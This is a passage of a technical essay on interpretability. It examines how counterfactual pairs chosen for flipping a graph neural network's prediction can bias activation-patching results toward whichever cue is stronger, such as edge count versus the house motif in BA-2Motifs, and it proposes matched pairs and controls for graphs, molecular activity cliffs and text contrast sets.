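The choice of pair therefore matters a great deal. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, states that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. For multiple-choice questions, it uses property-flipping pairs, which change the correct answer by changing the answer symbols or the order of the answers. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) also gives an example of a property-flipping pair, in which "The manager" calls for "is" and the other input calls for "are". Grammar determines the right answer, so a researcher can choose the pair without running the model.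 Counterfactual explainers instead run the model to choose the pair and do not check the right answer.

### Four kinds of pair

An edit may or may not change the prediction, and it may or may not change the ground-truth property. A flip filter, meaning a rule that keeps only pairs with different predictions, treats the four combinations like this:

| | Property changes | Property stays the same |
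|---|---|---|
| **Prediction changes** | kept | kept |
| **Prediction stays the same** | discarded | discarded |

If the property changes in a discarded pair but the prediction doesn't, the model has failed to respond to a change it is supposed to detect. Discarded pairs in which neither changes can serve as controls.

The filter also mixes the two kinds of pair it keeps, and on real data they can be hard to separate afterwards. In MEG's tests, for instance, adding one carbon flipped a toxicity prediction, but we can't tell which kind of pair this is without knowing the edited molecule's true toxicity.

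### A model that uses both cues

BA-2Motifs makes it possible to follow all four kinds of pair, because its edge-count shortcut is real. The published averages only suggested that house graphs have 26 edges and cycle graphs 25. Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, give the range for each class. The average number of neighbours per node is 2.00 in every cycle graph and 2.08 in every house graph. With 25 nodes, and each edge counting towards two of them, that makes 25 and 26 edges. (The overall averages in other papers don't quite fit, so copies of the dataset may differ.)

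Imagine a model with two internal units. One holds $h$, which is 1 if the graph contains a house and 0 otherwise. The other holds $m$, the number of edges. The model adds them up as

$$s = h + 2(m - 25.5) - 0.5$$

and predicts "house" when $s$ is above 0. An ordinary house graph scores 1.5 and an ordinary cycle graph −1.5, so the model classifies every graph in the dataset correctly.

We take a house graph as the clean graph, edit it in four ways, and patch each unit's clean value into the run on each edited graph.

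| Edit | House? | Edges | Score | Prediction | Recovery from $h$ | Recovery from $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside deletion:** delete an edge outside the motif | yes | 25 | −0.5 | flips | 0 | 1 |
| **Inner deletion:** delete the house's inner edge | no | 25 | −1.5 | flips | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| **Balanced conversion:** delete the inner edge and add an edge in the base | no | 26 | 0.5 | same | 1 | 0 |
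| **Outside swap:** delete one base edge and add another | yes | 26 | 1.5 | same | undefined | undefined |

After the inner deletion, for example, restoring $h$ raises the score from −1.5 to −0.5, one third of the gap of 3. Restoring $m$ raises it to 0.5, two thirds of the gap. In the balanced conversion, the new edge has to go in the base because joining two non-neighbouring nodes of the cycle would make another house.

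The balanced conversion is the only edit of the four that isolates the house unit, and the flip filter discards it. More generally, no pair that starts from an ordinary house graph and passes the filter can give the house unit a recovery above one third. To flip the prediction, the edit has to lower the edge count by at least one, which takes at least 2 off the score, while losing the house takes off only 1.

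A search limited to single deletions has 26 choices, and all of them flip the prediction:

- 20 deletions leave the house intact.
- 5 deletions remove an outer edge of the house and leave neither motif.
- 1 deletion removes the inner edge and leaves a cycle.

The house unit's recovery is 0 for the 20 outside deletions and one third for the other six, so the average over all 26 is 2/26, or about 0.08. Dividing the total movement by the total gap, which gives less weight to pairs with small gaps, raises the figure only to 0.10.

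Starting from a cycle graph is worse. There are 275 places to add an edge, and every addition flips the prediction, but only five create a house. The house unit's average recovery is then about 0.006.

The house accounts for one third of the score difference between an ordinary house graph and an ordinary cycle graph, so the single deletions understate its contribution by a factor of more than four.

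The average of 0.08 is low mainly because most of the edges lie outside the motif, so a search that picks at random among equally small edits will usually pick one of those. The filter can't be the only cause, because it removed none of the 26 deletions.

If the original graph is connected, requiring the edited graph to stay connected excludes all 20 deletions outside the house and leaves the six inside it. This raises the house unit's average recovery to one third. Checks like this can't raise it further without admitting pairs that don't flip the prediction.

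### The filter favours the stronger cue

It would be natural to conclude that flip filters favour shortcuts. But the same arithmetic with the weights reversed gives a different answer:

$$s = 2h + (m - 25.5) - 1$$

Ordinary house and cycle graphs still score 1.5 and −1.5. The outside deletion now lowers the score only to 0.5, so the prediction stays the same and the filter discards the pair. The balanced conversion lowers the score to −0.5, which flips the prediction, so the filter keeps that pair. The inner deletion still flips the prediction, and the house unit now accounts for two thirds of the recovery.

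Suppose a researcher has one outside deletion, one inner deletion and one balanced conversion. These are the average recoveries from the house unit before and after filtering:

| Stronger cue | House's share of the difference between ordinary graphs | All three pairs | Only pairs that flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge count | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| House | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.83 |

In both models, keeping only pairs that flip the prediction exaggerates whichever cue already has more weight. This filter favours a shortcut only if the shortcut is the stronger cue. When the true property is stronger, the filter hides the shortcut because it discards the one pair that differs only in edge count.

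This is probably the more worrying case for anyone checking a model before use. A weak shortcut may do no harm on ordinary graphs but still change the prediction when the true evidence is faint, and a patching study could easily miss it if it only uses pairs that flip the prediction.

### Whether explainers take the smallest flip

The argument depends on explainers finding the smallest edit that flips the prediction, but they vary widely in how close they come. A brute-force search that tries single edits first does find it, while generators such as CLEAR and GIST often make dozens of edits. Their pairs are still selected for flipping the prediction, because only outputs that flip it count as counterfactuals. The selection problem can therefore arise even when the edits are large.

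Searches also break ties in different ways. In the first model above, all 26 deletions are the same size, but deleting a house edge lowers the score by 3 and deleting an outside edge lowers it by 2. A gradient search makes the fastest changes to the edges that affect the score most, so it would tend to choose a house edge if a trained network responded to fractional edges in the same proportions. DR-CFGNN's ranking would also favour a house edge, because it rewards a large drop in confidence.

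In this example, a gradient search would give pairs with a house recovery of one third instead of 0.08, which is better than picking at random. This suggests that "cheapest flip" is ambiguous, because looking for the fewest edits and looking for the largest effect per edit can lead to different pairs.

### How often models learn the shortcut

Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda offer the most direct evidence that trained GNNs differ in which cue they use. They trained graph isomorphism networks (GIN), another kind of convolutional network called GC, and graph echo state networks (GESN) on BA-2Motifs and three similar datasets. A GESN applies the same update repeatedly, using random weights that training never changes. The best model of each kind reached 100% accuracy on the training, validation and test graphs of every dataset.

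They then used attribution methods, which score how much each node contributes to a prediction. These included integrated gradients (IG), which adds up gradients between a blank input and the real one, and class activation mapping (CAM), which reads each node's contribution to the output directly. They compared the scores with two possible answers. The motif's nodes should rank highest if the model detects motifs, whereas they reasoned that nodes with more than three neighbours should rank highest if it uses the average number of neighbours. In the table, 0.5 is what random scores would give and 1 is a perfect match.

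| Model on BA-2Motifs | Match with motif nodes (IG / CAM) | Match with high-degree nodes (IG / CAM) |
|---|---|---|
| GESN | 0.78 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| GIN | 1.00 / 0.91 | 0.41 / 0.81 |
| GC | 0.89 / 0.84 | 0.96 / 0.97 |

The GESN appears to have learned the edge-count rule and the GIN the motif, a difference their accuracy would not have shown.

The GC result is less clear. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that the two convolutional networks used the motifs to solve the tasks, but on BA-2Motifs both methods' explanations of GC match the high-degree nodes more closely than the motifs. They suggest that gradients favour high-degree nodes when the node features carry no information. This could explain the rise in the IG score but not the rise in the CAM score from 0.84 to 0.97, so GC may well have used edge count, at least in part.

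In one of the datasets, HouseColors, the label depends on whether a house is green or blue. The average number of neighbours covers the same range in both classes, from 2.03 to 2.35, so that shortcut was unavailable. All three networks matched the intended motif, with scores of at least 0.947 from both methods. The two remaining datasets had a degree shortcut like the one in BA-2Motifs, and the GESN appears to have used it on both.

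These are attribution scores, though, not interventions. Fontanesi and colleagues didn't test the GESN on a cycle graph with 26 edges. That test would show whether the GESN follows the edge count when the two rules disagree.

Counterfactual searches give more mixed evidence. In a comparison by Villia and colleagues, about 40% of the single edits that flipped the prediction on BA-2Motifs missed the motif. They treat low motif proximity as a limitation of the explainers, arguing that "altering the prediction requires modifying the motif itself". That is true only if the model uses the motif; if it counts edges, for example, an edit in the base graph accurately reflects what it does.

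But they did not test whether edge count caused those flips, and it probably does not fully explain them. In the constructed model with the stronger edge cue, a random choice among the single edits that flip the prediction would miss the motif about 68% of the time, averaged over house and cycle graphs. The edits that flipped the actual network's predictions missed the motif considerably less often. Some of these flips may also reflect fragility, where an unusual edit pushes the prediction over the boundary without involving any feature associated with the label in the training data.

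### Shortcuts inside the motif

A shortcut can also be a part of the true motif. In BA-2Motifs, a triangle is enough to separate the classes, because neither the five-node cycle nor a tree contains one.

A model might predict "house" whenever a graph contains a triangle. Three of the house's six edges form the triangle, and deleting any of them flips the prediction. Deleting any of the other three also destroys the house but leaves the triangle intact, so the prediction stays the same. A filter that requires a flip therefore keeps only the deletions that break the triangle.

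Every remaining pair has an edit inside the motif, so motif proximity would be 1. Every pair also changes the ground-truth property, so the set passes both checks. A patching study using these pairs would find the triangle detector. A researcher could mistake it for a house detector, and the filter would have removed the pairs that could reveal the error.

*A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks* (Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues, 2025) explains that a message-passing GNN can distinguish nodes only by the pattern of neighbours, neighbours' neighbours and so on that messages can carry. If all the nodes have the same features, such a network cannot distinguish a six-node cycle from two separate triangles, because every node in both graphs has two neighbours, each of which also has two neighbours. A trained GNN may therefore have no unit that corresponds neatly to "house"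 or even to "triangle". It may instead have a collection of neighbour-count patterns that happen to occur with the house, which makes the difference between the true property and a shortcut a matter of degree.

### Finding the shortcut can be the right answer

Patching is used to study a model, so there is a good case for using pairs that reflect whatever the model does. If the model counts edges, a patching study that finds the edge-counting mechanism has succeeded. Failure to find a house detector, which the model may not have, is a poor reason to reject the pairs.

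Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, make the related case about judging explanations. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, set out the problems it raises:

- **Redundant explanations.** Several features may each be enough to determine the label, and the model may have learned only one of them.
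- **Weak models.** A model that predicts poorly may use something else entirely.
- **Trivial explanations.** On some datasets, a random choice of nodes or edges already matches the ground truth, so a good score means little.

In the first two situations, an explainer can describe the model perfectly and still score badly against the ground truth. *BAGEL* (2022), another benchmark, also warns that it isn't always clear whether a model used the ground truth in its decision.

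The published code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* runs three experiments, named infection, community and saturation. *GraphFramEx* (2022) lists five explainers in the study, and none of them searches for counterfactual graphs, so the study's evidence does not come from counterfactual pairs. Its reasoning still applies to them. A low motif proximity may mean that the explainer is poor or that the model ignores the motif, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

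When a graph contains several valid explanations for its label, a pair chosen to flip the prediction may change only the one the model uses. For the MUTAG dataset of molecules, Agarwal and colleagues accept a carbon ring with either an NH₂ or an NO₂ group as a valid explanation for mutagenicity. Suppose a molecule has both groups and a model has learned to recognise only NO₂. Removing the NO₂ group flips the prediction, although by this rule the molecule is still mutagenic. The pair is therefore strong evidence that the model depends on NO₂, but poor evidence about mutagenicity.

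The first constructed model supports this defence more strongly than the recovery figures suggest. For graphs with 25 or 26 edges, the predicted class depends only on the edge count. A house with 25 edges scores −0.5, so the model classifies it as a cycle. A cycle with 26 edges scores 0.5, so the model classifies it as a house. The house unit changes the score, but never by enough to change the class. If the question is what determines the predicted class, edge count is the correct answer, and the flip-filtered pairs identify it.

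Pairs chosen to flip the prediction mislead a researcher who asks whether the model has learned anything about houses. With the edge term held at 0, the score becomes $h - 0.5$, which classifies every house and cycle graph correctly. The model therefore contains a complete solution to the task, but the average recovery for the unit that holds it was only 0.08. Someone trying to repair the model might retrain it from scratch when disabling one unit would have been enough.

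The defence works for conclusions about what flips the model's prediction, but not for conclusions about what else the model represents or the relative size of each contribution on ordinary graphs.

Unlike many other explanations, a counterfactual pair can be checked by rerunning the model and confirming the flip. By contrast, *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* shows that GNNs designed to explain themselves can reach optimal accuracy while giving explanations unrelated to how they infer the label. Most faithfulness metrics can fail to detect this. A confirmed flip proves that the edit as a whole affected the prediction, but it doesn't show whether the lost house, the lower edge count or some other consequence of the edit was responsible.

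### Property-flipping pairs can hide a shortcut

Selecting pairs by the ground-truth property has the opposite weakness, because it can hide the model's shortcuts. In the first constructed model, a researcher who used only balanced conversions would find that the house unit accounts for all the recovery and the edge-count unit for none. They would naturally conclude that the model detects houses, although the edge count has twice the weight and decides every prediction.

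As before, patching can't detect the unit that holds a cue if the cue is the same in both graphs of a pair. The balanced conversion keeps the edge count constant, so patching can't detect the unit that holds the edge count.

The mistake is easier to catch, however, because it shows in the predictions. After every balanced conversion, this model still predicts "house" for a graph that contains only a cycle. A researcher who records the predictions will see these errors and start looking for another cue. A flip filter would have removed these pairs, so the researcher would not have seen the errors.

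Property-flipping pairs that change both cues avoid the blind spot but mix the effects of the two cues. The inner deletion changes both the property and the prediction, and two thirds of the recovery comes from edge count. Patching can separate the two effects here because different units encode the house and the edge count. If a trained network combined them in the same activations, patching with this pair would show that those activations matter but not which cue accounts for the effect.

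*MINAR* shows that changing several cues at once can still reveal a shortcut. Its corruption altered the inputs for both distance and reachability, so a separate reachability calculation could also have shown up. He et al. found the distance shortcut without selecting for pairs that flipped the prediction.

### When the two kinds of pair agree

The choice between the two kinds of pair matters much less for a model that has learned only the task. If the score is $h - 0.5$, the 20 deletions outside the house do not change the score. The six deletions inside the house all destroy it and flip the prediction, and the house unit's recovery is always 1. CLEAR's pairs on Community were close to this case, since the prediction and the true density class mostly changed together.

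Whether a pair flips the property depends on how the property is defined. Five of those six deletions leave a graph with neither motif, which a two-class model has to classify, wrongly, as a cycle. These pairs flip the property "contains a house" but do not convert one class into the other.

Researchers could also dispute which property is the true one. Fontanesi and colleagues call the degree rule a second ground truth, because it labels every graph in BA-2Motifs as accurately as the motif does. The motif is the real answer and the edge count a shortcut only because the dataset's designers intended it that way. The two rules disagree only on graphs outside the dataset, such as a house graph with 25 edges. Counterfactual searches produce such graphs, so a researcher has to decide which rule applies before classifying any pairs.

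The main difficulty is knowing in advance whether a model has learned only the task. Accuracy can't establish this, as the GIN and the GESN both scored 100%. Agreement among pairs selected for flipping the prediction can't establish it either, because the selection may have removed the pairs that disagreed.

A researcher could test the bias directly by training the same two networks on BA-2Motifs, finding all the single edits that flip each prediction, and comparing patching results from those pairs with results from balanced conversions. If the attribution scores are right, most of the GESN's flips should leave the house motif intact, and patching should identify different components for the two sets of pairs. Most of the GIN's flips should alter the house, and patching should identify largely the same components for both sets. If the GIN's flips also left the house intact, fragility would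 be a better explanation than a learned shortcut.

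## Building a set of pairs that can separate the task from the shortcut

Before building any pairs, a researcher should write down the claim that the patching results are meant to support. The claim that certain components decide the prediction is about the model's behaviour, so it can be tested on pairs in which the prediction changes, whatever else the edit did. Testing whether those components detect one property, such as the house, requires pairs in which the house appears or disappears while other cues, such as edge count, stay the same.

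Zhang and Nanda showed that patching results can depend heavily on which words are changed. GPT-2 small, a language model, can complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier work had found three attention heads (components that move information between words) that copy the answer to the end of the sentence. Patching missed most of these heads when Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", but almost every version of the method found all three when they changed the two names at the start. They recommend trying several ways of changing the prompt.

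### The procedure

1. Write a program that checks the ground-truth property of any graph.
2. Collect pairs from an explainer, undo their redundant edits, and build other pairs directly.
3. Run the model and the checker on both graphs of every pair, and sort the pairs into four groups by whether the prediction and the property change.
4. Patch each group separately. For each one, report the number of pairs, the average gap in the model's output and the recovery for each component.

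For BA-2Motifs, the checker can search all 53,130 sets of five nodes for a house or a five-node cycle. It has to reject cycles with an extra edge across the middle, because the outline of every house is a five-node cycle. It also needs four possible outputs (house, cycle, both or neither), since an edit can break a motif or create a second one in the base. A good first test is whether it reproduces the labels of all 1,000 original graphs.

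Reporting each kind of pair separately matters because an average over all the pairs depends on how many of each kind the researcher collected. In the constructed models, for example, the house unit's recovery is 0 for outside deletions and 1 for balanced conversions, so the average could be anything in between.

### Three graphs that separate the motif from the edge count

The balanced conversion from the previous section removes a house's inner edge and then adds a base edge. We call the original graph House-26, the graph after the removal Cycle-25, and the final graph Cycle-26.

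A researcher can also start from a cycle graph. Adding any of the five chords gives House-26, and adding a base edge instead gives Cycle-26. The table shows how the two constructed models from the previous section score each graph. A positive score means "house".

| Graph | Motif | Edges | Score if edge count is stronger | Score if the house is stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle-25 | cycle | 25 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
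| Cycle-26 | cycle | 26 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| House-26 | house | 26 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Of the two cues, motif and edge count, Cycle-25 and Cycle-26 differ only in edge count, Cycle-26 and House-26 differ only in motif, and Cycle-25 and House-26 differ in both.

When a pair changes a single cue, the unit that holds that cue has a recovery of 1 in both models, so recovery can't show which cue is stronger. The size of the gap shows this, because the extra edge moves the score by 2 and the house moves it by 1 in the first model, and these figures are reversed in the second. The procedure therefore requires both recovery and the size of the gap.

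A connected House-25 can't exist. In any graph, the number of independent cycles equals the number of edges, minus the number of nodes, plus the number of connected pieces. A connected graph with 25 nodes and 25 edges therefore has exactly one cycle, but a house contains three: the triangle, the square and the outline. So a researcher can't test whether the house's effect depends on the edge count unless they accept a graph in two pieces.

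If the base is a tree, each cycle graph allows 5 choices of chord and 171 choices of base edge, which gives 855 sets of three graphs. These sets share almost all their edges, so it is best to average the results for each original graph before comparing across originals.

### What else to match

The position of the added base edge also matters, because joining two tree nodes that are d steps apart creates a cycle of d + 1 nodes. A distance of two gives a triangle, three gives a square, and four gives a second five-node cycle.

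This helps expose a model that has learned to detect triangles instead of houses. Such a model would change its prediction between Cycle-25 and Cycle-26 if the new edge created a triangle, but not if the edge joined distant nodes. A model that counts edges would respond the same way in both cases.

The pairs also need to control for degree (the number of neighbours a node has), because the echo state network in the previous section appeared to rely on nodes with many neighbours. Cycle-26 and House-26 have the same number of nodes of each degree if the base edge joins two nodes that had two neighbours each, and the chord is one of the three, out of five, that avoid the node linking the motif to the base.

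A pair can even preserve the degree of every node. To build one from a house graph, we can delete the inner edge and one base edge, then connect each end of the deleted inner edge to a different end of the deleted base edge, without duplicating an existing edge. The result is a connected graph with 26 edges and a five-node cycle in place of the house. In a network that sums messages and starts from identical node features, each node has the same vector in both graphs after layer 1, so the difference first appears in layer 2. However, this takes four edits instead of two, and the cycle has three links to the base instead of one.

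In node classification, edits should also be matched on their distance from the target node. In a three-layer network that sums messages, editing an edge can't affect a target three or more steps from the edge's nearest end. A control edit that far away would have no effect, regardless of what the model had learned.

The two graphs in a pair cannot match on everything. By the cycle formula, replacing the house with a cycle while keeping the number of nodes the same must change the edge count, the number of connected pieces or the number of cycles elsewhere. More generally, if two graphs matched on every pattern that messages can carry, a message-passing GNN would give the same output for both, and there would be no difference for patching to restore.

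In practice, the researcher can match the cues that the model is most likely to use and vary the others from pair to pair. For example, placing the base edge at random makes its side effects differ between pairs while the change of motif stays the same. Some side effects will remain, because every Cycle-26 graph has a cycle in its base and no training graph does. Pairs of Cycle-26 graphs with different base edges can serve as a control. If the output changes as much within these pairs as it does between Cycle-26 and House-26, the model is reacting to the unusual base.

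The redundancy check should come before the compensating edit. A compensating edit often has no effect on the prediction, so a later check would remove it and undo the match.

### Testing the pairs on a planted shortcut

A researcher can test the pairs themselves on a model whose shortcut is already known. The test described here is a proposal.

A network trained on data with a built-in shortcut might learn the motif anyway, and nobody would know which neurons held which cue. A cleaner approach is to join two separate networks: a hand-built edge counter and a network trained on all three kinds of graph to recognise houses. The researcher confirms that the house network's score barely changes between Cycle-25 and Cycle-26. The combined model adds the two networks' scores with chosen weights. Because the networks share no neurons, the researcher knows in advance which cue each component carries.

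The researcher then patches the combined model with the pairs under test. There are three main outcomes:

- Patching credits each network with roughly its known contribution. The pairs can separate these two cues.
- Only the network with the larger weight shows up. The pairs hide the weaker cue, as a filter for changed predictions can.
- The house detector gets credit on pairs that should change only the edge count. The added edge disturbs the detector, so the edit is not as clean as it seemed.

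Repeating the test with smaller and smaller weights on one network would show how weak a cue can become before the pairs fail to reveal it. A set of pairs that fails in this easy case is unlikely to work on an ordinary network, where the same neurons may carry both cues, though good results here don't guarantee that it will.

### Testing whether results transfer between groups

The second proposed test checks whether the components found with one group of pairs also explain the model's behaviour on another. Suppose patching with an explainer's pairs identifies ten components. The researcher then patches all ten at once on Cycle-26 and House-26 pairs, which were chosen without the explainer.

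If the ten components close most of the gap, the explainer's pairs led to the parts of the network that respond to the motif, and bias is a small concern for this network. If the gap is clear but the components close little of it, the pairs missed a mechanism that responds to the motif. If there is hardly any gap, the network makes little use of the motif, so there was little for the pairs to reveal.

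The test should also run in reverse, from the matched pairs to the explainer's pairs, which may depend on edge count instead. Ten randomly chosen components provide a baseline, since a large enough set of components will restore the gap for any group of pairs.

A bad data split can easily make this test too lenient. Dablander, Hanser and colleagues (2023) describe the problem for pairs of molecules in *Exploring QSAR Models for Activity-Cliff Prediction*. If a random split puts the pairs (1, 2) and (1, 3) in the training set and (2, 3) in the test set, every test molecule has already appeared in training. To avoid this, they split the individual molecules first and form the pairs afterwards. For BA-2Motifs, all pairs built from one original graph should go on the same side of the split.

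The comparison also has to stay within one trained network. When He and colleagues retrained their shortest-path model from four other starting points, they found circuits that did the same job but used different neurons each time, so neurons can't be matched across networks by their number.

### Molecules: activity cliffs

No short program can compute how strongly a molecule binds to a protein, but laboratories can measure it. An activity cliff is a pair of similar molecules with very different potency against the same target, usually a protein. In an example from Dablander and colleagues, adding one hydroxyl group (an oxygen and a hydrogen) to a molecule made it almost 1,000 times as potent at blocking factor Xa, an enzyme in blood clotting. The measured potency changed, so the pair is property-flipping.

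*Activity Cliff Prediction* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents a large dataset of such pairs called ACNet. Each is a matched molecular pair, two molecules that differ at a single site. A public database yielded 21,352 pairs with at least a 100-fold difference in potency and 423,282 with less than a tenfold difference. The final dataset is slightly smaller because it leaves out targets with very few cliffs.

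ACNet suits patching because the shared core gives most atoms a clear counterpart. But the group at the changed site can contain up to 13 non-hydrogen atoms, so a researcher should start with the smallest replacements. The pairs with similar potency can serve as controls, and the best control would be the same replacement on a different core, where it made little difference to potency.

*Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs* (van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni, 2022) introduces another dataset, MoleculeACE. It covers 30 targets and defines a cliff as a potency difference of at least tenfold between molecules that are more than 90% similar on at least one of three measures. A bug initially mislabelled some cliffs. *Correction to "Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs"* (2023) gives the corrected figures of 48,714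 molecules, of which between 9% and 54% belong to a cliff, depending on the target. The dataset labels molecules rather than pairs, so a researcher has to reconstruct the pairs.

A tenfold difference in potency is a risky threshold. *Combining IC50 or Ki Values from Different Sources* (Landrum and Riniker, 2024) compared repeated measurements of the same compound against the same target, using two common measures of potency, IC50 and Ki. When the measurements came from different experiments, 27% differed by more than tenfold for IC50 and 30% for Ki. ACNet uses Ki, which chemists generally expect to be more comparable between laboratories.

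Choosing the pairs with the largest differences makes this problem worse, because it also selects for measurement errors. In Dablander and colleagues' data for a dopamine receptor, only 461 of 35,484 matched pairs were cliffs of at least 100-fold. Even a small error rate among the other pairs could add many false cliffs. The safest pairs differ by at least 100-fold and come from the same experiment.

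Even a real cliff is of little use for patching if the model doesn't respond to it. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *GraphCliff* that ordinary GNNs give the two molecules of a cliff almost the same internal vector. For a graph convolutional network on one target with many cliffs, the distance between the vectors correlated at only 0.04 with the difference in potency. Their own network reached 0.21, which is still weak.

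Across the 30 targets, the convolutional network's typical error on cliff molecules was 0.97 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about nine. A tenfold cliff is therefore only slightly larger than the model's usual error. Dablander and colleagues likewise found that models often miss cliffs when they are not given the potency of either molecule.

Cliffs that the model predicts correctly are the right pairs for studying how it handles a change it has learned, but keeping only those brings back the filter described as a problem in the previous section. A researcher should report how many cliffs the model missed, because those show which changes it does not respond to.

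Some cliffs can't be used with certain models. *The Geometry of Activity Cliffs* (2026) points out that molecules that differ only in their three-dimensional arrangement can look identical in two-dimensional fingerprints. The paper is about fingerprints, but a GNN that receives only atoms and bonds has the same limitation.

Researchers have already used measured differences to test other kinds of explanation. *Structure-Aware Compound–Protein Affinity Prediction via Graph Neural Networks with Group Lasso Regularization* checks whether the scores for the atoms that differ have the same direction as the measured change in activity. *Framework for evaluating explainable AI in antimicrobial drug discovery* uses 300 activity cliffs among antibiotics. For a graph network, the explanation assigned a negative contribution to some structure outside the drug's core in 79% of the usable cases. Both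 tests use attribution scores, but the same pairs could be used for patching.

Cliffs also exist for properties other than potency. *When Molecular Similarity Works* (2026) proposes a benchmark for them, which could extend this approach to quantum-chemical properties, for example.

### Text: contrast sets and MiCE

Language researchers have built both kinds of pair. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small changes to test examples, usually to change the correct label. In one example about an astronaut's career, replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of two events. The edits are meant to preserve any misleading patterns in the original wording, just as a graph edit can change the motif while holding the edge count fixed.

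Gardner and colleagues advise against consulting a model while making the edits, because its quirks could influence the choices. With graphs, a researcher should likewise settle the construction rules before looking at any predictions. On the ten datasets Gardner and colleagues tested, models scored up to 25% lower on contrast sets than on the original test sets. For many of the datasets, one person could produce roughly 1,000 examples in about a week.

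They also stress that contrast sets can show that a model has failed to learn the task but can't confirm that it has learned it, because no set covers every possible edit. Matched graph pairs have the same limitation. They can rule out edge count as the shortcut, for example, but the model may still rely on a cue that nobody thought to match.

MiCE works more like a counterfactual explainer. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, train a language model to fill gaps in a text so that the text fits a chosen label. MiCE then blanks out the words that most affect the prediction, fills the gaps, and searches for the smallest share of words it can replace this way to change the prediction.

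It changed the prediction for every film review in the test and for at least 91% of examples in two other tasks. The edited texts read naturally, but the edits changed 17% to 34% of the words on average. Even 17% of a 230-word film review is about 40 words, which is far too many for a minimal pair.

Ross and colleagues used these edits to find misleading patterns that a model had picked up from its training data, which supports using prediction-flipping pairs to look for shortcuts. Contrast sets are the better example to follow when studying how a network performs the task itself, provided the researcher picks the smallest edits. Some contrast sets rewrite several phrases at once, whereas changing one word keeps the two texts aligned.

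The table matches each purpose to a source of pairs and a control.

| Purpose | Source of pairs | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Explain what changes the prediction | Explainer pairs without redundant edits | Edits of the same size that leave the prediction unchanged |
| Find the components that detect a motif | Cycle-26 and House-26 | Two Cycle-26 graphs with different base edges |
| Test whether a model counts edges | Cycle-25 and Cycle-26 | The same test with the new edge in other positions |
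| Look for unknown shortcuts | Explainer pairs in which the property stays the same | Random edits of the same size at the same distance from the target |
| Study predicted potency | Cliffs of at least 100-fold from one experiment | The same replacement on a core where potency barely changes |
| Study a language task | Contrast sets with one-word edits | One-word edits that keep the correct label |
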